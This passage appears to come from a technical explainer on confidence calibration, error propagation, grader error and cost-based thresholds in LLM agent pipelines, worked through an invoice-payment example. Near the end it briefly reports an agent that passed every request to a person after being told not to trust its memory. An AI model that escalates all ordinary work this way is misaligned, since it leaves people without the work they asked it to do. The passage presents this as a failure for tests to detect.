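On ALFWorld, the step count predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence, because successful runs finish early and failing ones tend to continue to the limit. Llama's stated confidence even tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, the differences between stated confidence and the step count were too uncertain to favour either. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72 percent of the same HotpotQA questions correctly, against Qwen's 66 percent, but its calibration error was twice as high, at 0.248. However, its stated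 confidence ranked runs better than the step count did. A developer therefore can't assume that a confidence signal that works in one system will work in another.

Calibration also changed during the run, which a single calibration error does not show. On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated confidence was 0.17 below the actual success rate at the first step and 0.32 above it at the sixth. On ALFWorld, it went from 0.12 below in the first ten steps to 0.42 above in the last ten. Late overconfidence appeared in all four combinations of model and task. Recalibrating on all steps together cut the HotpotQA error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. The invoice system should therefore report the gap between confidence and success rate separately after each module, and keep its sign, because positive and negative gaps can cancel out in an average.

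In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues could also see when a warning would have been useful. They used its built-in planner, which can calculate the remaining distance to the goal, to find the first action that moved the agent further away. This error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in that action. In roughly 60 percent of these runs, the agent later recovered the lost distance, but only 10 percent succeeded with Qwen and 8 percent with Llama, because recovering had used too many of the available steps.

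A confidence score computed at the end of such a run may be accurate, but by then it is too late to save the run. Stated confidence in each action also gave little warning of failure. For the invoice system, the useful measurement is one the code can take before it sends the payment.

The long runs used only two mid-sized open models, and Lin and colleagues did not test trained estimators such as SAUP. They found that recalibrating on 25 labelled HotpotQA runs improved the calibration of stated confidence in about three quarters of repeated trials, and that using 200 did so almost always. More labels did not make stated confidence better at separating successful runs from failures, so a system with a low AUROC needs a better confidence signal.

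### Measuring how disturbances spread

The varied-uncertainty and planted-error tests both disturb one module and look for an effect further along. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) proposes general measures of how such disturbances spread through a graph of language model calls. It compares pairs of runs and calculates the distance between each module's two outputs. For a category such as "pay" or "refuse", the distance is 0 or 1. For a number, it is the difference divided by the larger value. For text, it is based on cosine similarity.

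The sensitivity of a connection from module i to module j is the average ratio of the two distances:

σᵢⱼ = average of dⱼ / dᵢ

A value above 1 means the receiver amplifies changes, and a value below 1 means it absorbs them. In the invoice system, changing the limit from 50,000 to 5,000 is a distance of 0.9. It reverses the decision on the $20,000 invoice, which is a distance of 1, so the ratio is 1.11. Changing the limit from 50,000 to 60,000 is a distance of 0.17 and does not change the decision, so the ratio is 0. If a test contains equal numbers of both changes, the average ratio is 0.56, and the connection counts as absorbing even though the dangerous misreading, 5,000, reverses the decision every time.

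Nilayam and Nayak found similar mixtures in practice and recommend looking at all the ratios, not just their average. In one of the two commercial assistants they tested, the search results had an average sensitivity of 1.13 to the module that rewrites the user's query, but a median of only 0.65. They also calculate how much more often the receiver's output changes when the sender's does. For this connection the increase was 99 percentage points, so almost any rewording changed the results, though usually not by much. In the other assistant, sensitivities reached 9.0. In a question-answering pipeline on HotpotQA, early search queries amplified changes, while the final answer absorbed most of the variation in the retrieved passages.

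A disturbance can also send a run along a different route. In the first assistant, 12.9 percent of repeated runs on the same input took different routes. When Nilayam and Nayak replaced the rewritten query with another version, the figure rose to 37.5 percent. A confidence score calibrated on one route may be wrong on another, as with the contracts that a threshold divided into two groups.

Repeated runs with the same settings rarely matched exactly. Even with random sampling switched off as far as the software allowed, 92.4 percent of pairs of runs in the first assistant differed somewhere. A tester who changes the extractor's weight and sees the confidence change should therefore compare that change with the variation between runs with identical settings.

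QUIVER measures how far outputs change, not whether they are right. It treats confidence scores like any other number, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.77 and a rise from 0.77 to 0.95 are both a distance of 0.19. A system that becomes more confident after a planted error can therefore get the same sensitivity as one that becomes less confident. Low sensitivity is also ambiguous, because it can result from a verifier correcting a false limit or from a reasoner ignoring the extractor's uncertainty. The tester still needs to know which direction the confidence should move and whether the final decision is right.

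The framework is more directly useful for deciding what to retest after a change. For each connection, Nilayam and Nayak estimate a "drift budget", which is roughly how much the sender's output can change before the receiver's output varies more than normal. If a new module stays within the budget, they would skip retesting the receiver. This shortcut is risky for confidence. Suppose the extractor's output has five equally weighted fields, and an update changes only the confidence, from 0.8 to 0.99. The total distance is 0.04, which may be within the budget, even though the update could push many doubtful invoices over the payment threshold. The confidence field should have its own budget.

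### The grader makes errors too

All five tests require someone or something to decide which results are right. For payments, an employee can check the contract. For long written answers, developers often grade with a language model, and its errors affect the measured calibration.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much of the uncertainty in such evaluations comes from the grader. In one example, three language models judged whether 141 answers were safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7 percent. The general effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

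Testing more cases does not remove the effect of choosing a particular judge. With J judges and N cases, a simplified formula for the variance of the average score is

variance = σ²_judge / J + σ²_case / N,

where σ²_judge is the variance between judges and σ²_case the variance between cases. As N grows, only the second part shrinks. Messing demonstrated the consequence with comparisons between chatbots' answers. The usual 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from one judge and one prompt, contained the average result of all the judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time at 2,000 comparisons. The intervals had become narrower around one judge's opinion.

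In the safety example, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts would lower the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost, and that a much larger design at 120 times the cost would lower it by only another 5 percent. It is therefore worth having several judges grade a small sample before running a large test.

Judges can agree and still be wrong, and Messing's method does not measure whether they are right. Suppose a grader accepts every right payment decision but also accepts half of the wrong ones, because it misreads the same blurred scans as the extractor. If the system is right 77 percent of the time, its measured accuracy would be 88.5 percent, and the gap from its reported confidence of 0.95 would appear to be 0.065 instead of 0.18. Grading 10,000 cases would bring the standard error down to 0.3 percentage points but would not correct the 11.5-point overestimate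 of accuracy.

If an employee grades a random sample as well, the tester can estimate the share s of right decisions that the grader accepts and the share f of wrong ones. The measured accuracy m then gives the true accuracy a:

a = (m − f) / (s − f) = (0.885 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.77

This correction assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of errors in the sample as in the full test. The experiments in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) give a reason to check that assumption. Prestige cues shifted language models' annotations by 12 to 13 points, and changes in context shifted them by 69 to 85. Such errors are systematic and can reverse a conclusion. The system's own confidence might similarly shift a grader's judgments, so testers should hide it from the grader.

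### Setting the threshold from costs

As before, suppose a wrong payment costs $500 and an employee can settle the question for $10. If "pay" is right with probability p, the expected cost of paying is (1 − p) × $500. Paying is cheaper than asking when

p > 1 − 10/500 = 0.98.

The operator's threshold of 0.9 would be correct if a wrong payment cost only $100.

Here p must be the actual share of decisions that are right, not the confidence the system reports. While the system reports 0.95 on every invoice, any threshold treats them all the same, so the operator can either pay all 1,000 unchecked, which costs $115,000 in errors, or have an employee check them all for $10,000.

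Once the code uses the extractor's weights, the confidence varies between invoices. The operator can then run the system on 1,000 invoices with known answers and count the errors at each confidence level. The counts in this table are invented.

| Reported confidence | Invoices | Wrong decisions | Cost of paying | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 400 | 4 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
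| 0.95 to 0.99 | 300 | 9 | $4,500 | $3,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 16 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Below 0.90 | 100 | 25 | $12,500 | $1,000 |

Paying invoices without checking them is cheaper only in the top group, so the threshold should be 0.99. The total cost is then $8,000. A threshold of 0.9 would cost $15,500, more than checking every invoice.

The operator should compare the costs within each group, because an average over all invoices above the threshold can be misleading. Of the 700 invoices with a confidence of at least 0.95, 13 are wrong, or 1.9 percent, which is just under the 2 percent limit set by the costs. But the invoices between 0.95 and 0.99 have an error rate of 3 percent, and checking them saves $1,500.

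### How many cases the test needs

To estimate a success rate p to within a margin m, with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

independent cases. For a success rate of 90 percent and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138, or about 140 cases. They must all be cases that the system would act on, since invoices below the threshold provide no direct evidence about the error rate above it.

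A test of this size can expose the original fault, because the operator would expect 7 errors in 140 payments and find about 32. But it is too small to confirm a threshold that requires 98 percent of payments to be right, because its 5-point margin of error is larger than the permitted 2 percent error rate. Estimating a 98 percent success rate to within 1 point takes about 750 cases. Even with the 400 invoices in the table's top group, 4 errors are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.3 to 2.6 percent. The operator should also confirm the chosen threshold on new cases, because the one that looks best in a single test may do so by chance.

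Related test cases provide less information than independent ones. Suppose the 140 invoices come from 20 suppliers, seven from each, and errors on invoices from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.5. The 140 invoices provide only as much information as 140 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 35 independent cases, and the margin of error doubles to 10 points. Stored memory makes such correlations likely. The same problem arises when a test uses several confidence readings from one run. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error by resampling complete runs, or complete games when several runs play the same one.

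### When to pay, verify, ask or stop

A system usually has more options than paying or asking. Suppose a verifier can reread the contract for $1. It flags 60 percent of wrong payments and 10 percent of right ones, and an employee resolves each flagged case for $10. If a payment is wrong with probability q, the expected cost of verifying is

1 + 10 × (0.6q + 0.1(1 − q)) + 500 × 0.4q = 2 + 205q.

The three parts are the verifier's fee, the employee's time and the errors the verifier misses. Suppose also that holding the invoice leads to a $30 late fee.

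| Action | Expected cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $500q | Calibrated confidence above 0.993 |
| Verify | $2 + $205q | Confidence between 0.961 and 0.993 |
| Ask an employee | $10 | Confidence below 0.961 |
| Stop and hold the invoice | $30 | Confidence below 0.94, if neither the verifier nor an employee can settle the question |

Verification is best in the middle range of confidence. At a confidence of 0.77, the verifier would miss too many errors, and verifying would have an expected cost of $49, almost five times the cost of asking. If the verifier reads the same blurred scan as the extractor, it will catch fewer of the extractor's errors, and the range in which it is worth using will shrink or disappear.

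The last row shows why confidence alone can't determine the action. Two invoices with a confidence of 0.77 need different responses if one contract has a clean copy and the other does not. Lin and colleagues use the term "intervention advantage" for the expected result of intervening minus the expected result of continuing. Asking about the first invoice saves an expected $105. If the employee can't read the second contract either, asking about that invoice saves nothing, but holding it saves $85. A simple threshold on risk is optimal only if the benefit of intervening rises with the risk.

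### Detecting a rule that always escalates

A test that counts only errors would give a perfect score to a rule that sends every invoice to an employee, because that rule makes no wrong payments. The agent that passed every request to a person after being told not to trust its memory failed in the same way. To detect this failure, the tester also has to count the correct decisions that the system completes alone.

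| Rule, for the 1,000 invoices above | Sent to an employee | Errors caught, of 54 | Right decisions completed alone, of 946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 1,000 | 54 | 0 |
| Ask below 0.99 | 600 | 50 | 396 |
| Ask about 600 at random | 600 | 32 | 378 |

The random rule is a useful baseline because it gives the employee the same amount of work as the threshold. If the threshold catches no more errors than random selection, the confidence score isn't helping to choose the cases. Asking the employee about every case may still be sensible when errors are very serious, but the system then needs no confidence score.

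Confidence can be well calibrated and still fail to distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, recalibration reduced the calibration error of Llama's stated confidence to below 0.001 by giving almost every step the same value, about 0.11. This was the success rate averaged over steps, which was lower than the 32 percent of runs that succeeded because failing runs were longer and contributed more steps. Any threshold above 0.11 would have stopped essentially every run, including those that were going to succeed. The problem is visible in the AUROC, which was 0.498, no better than chance.
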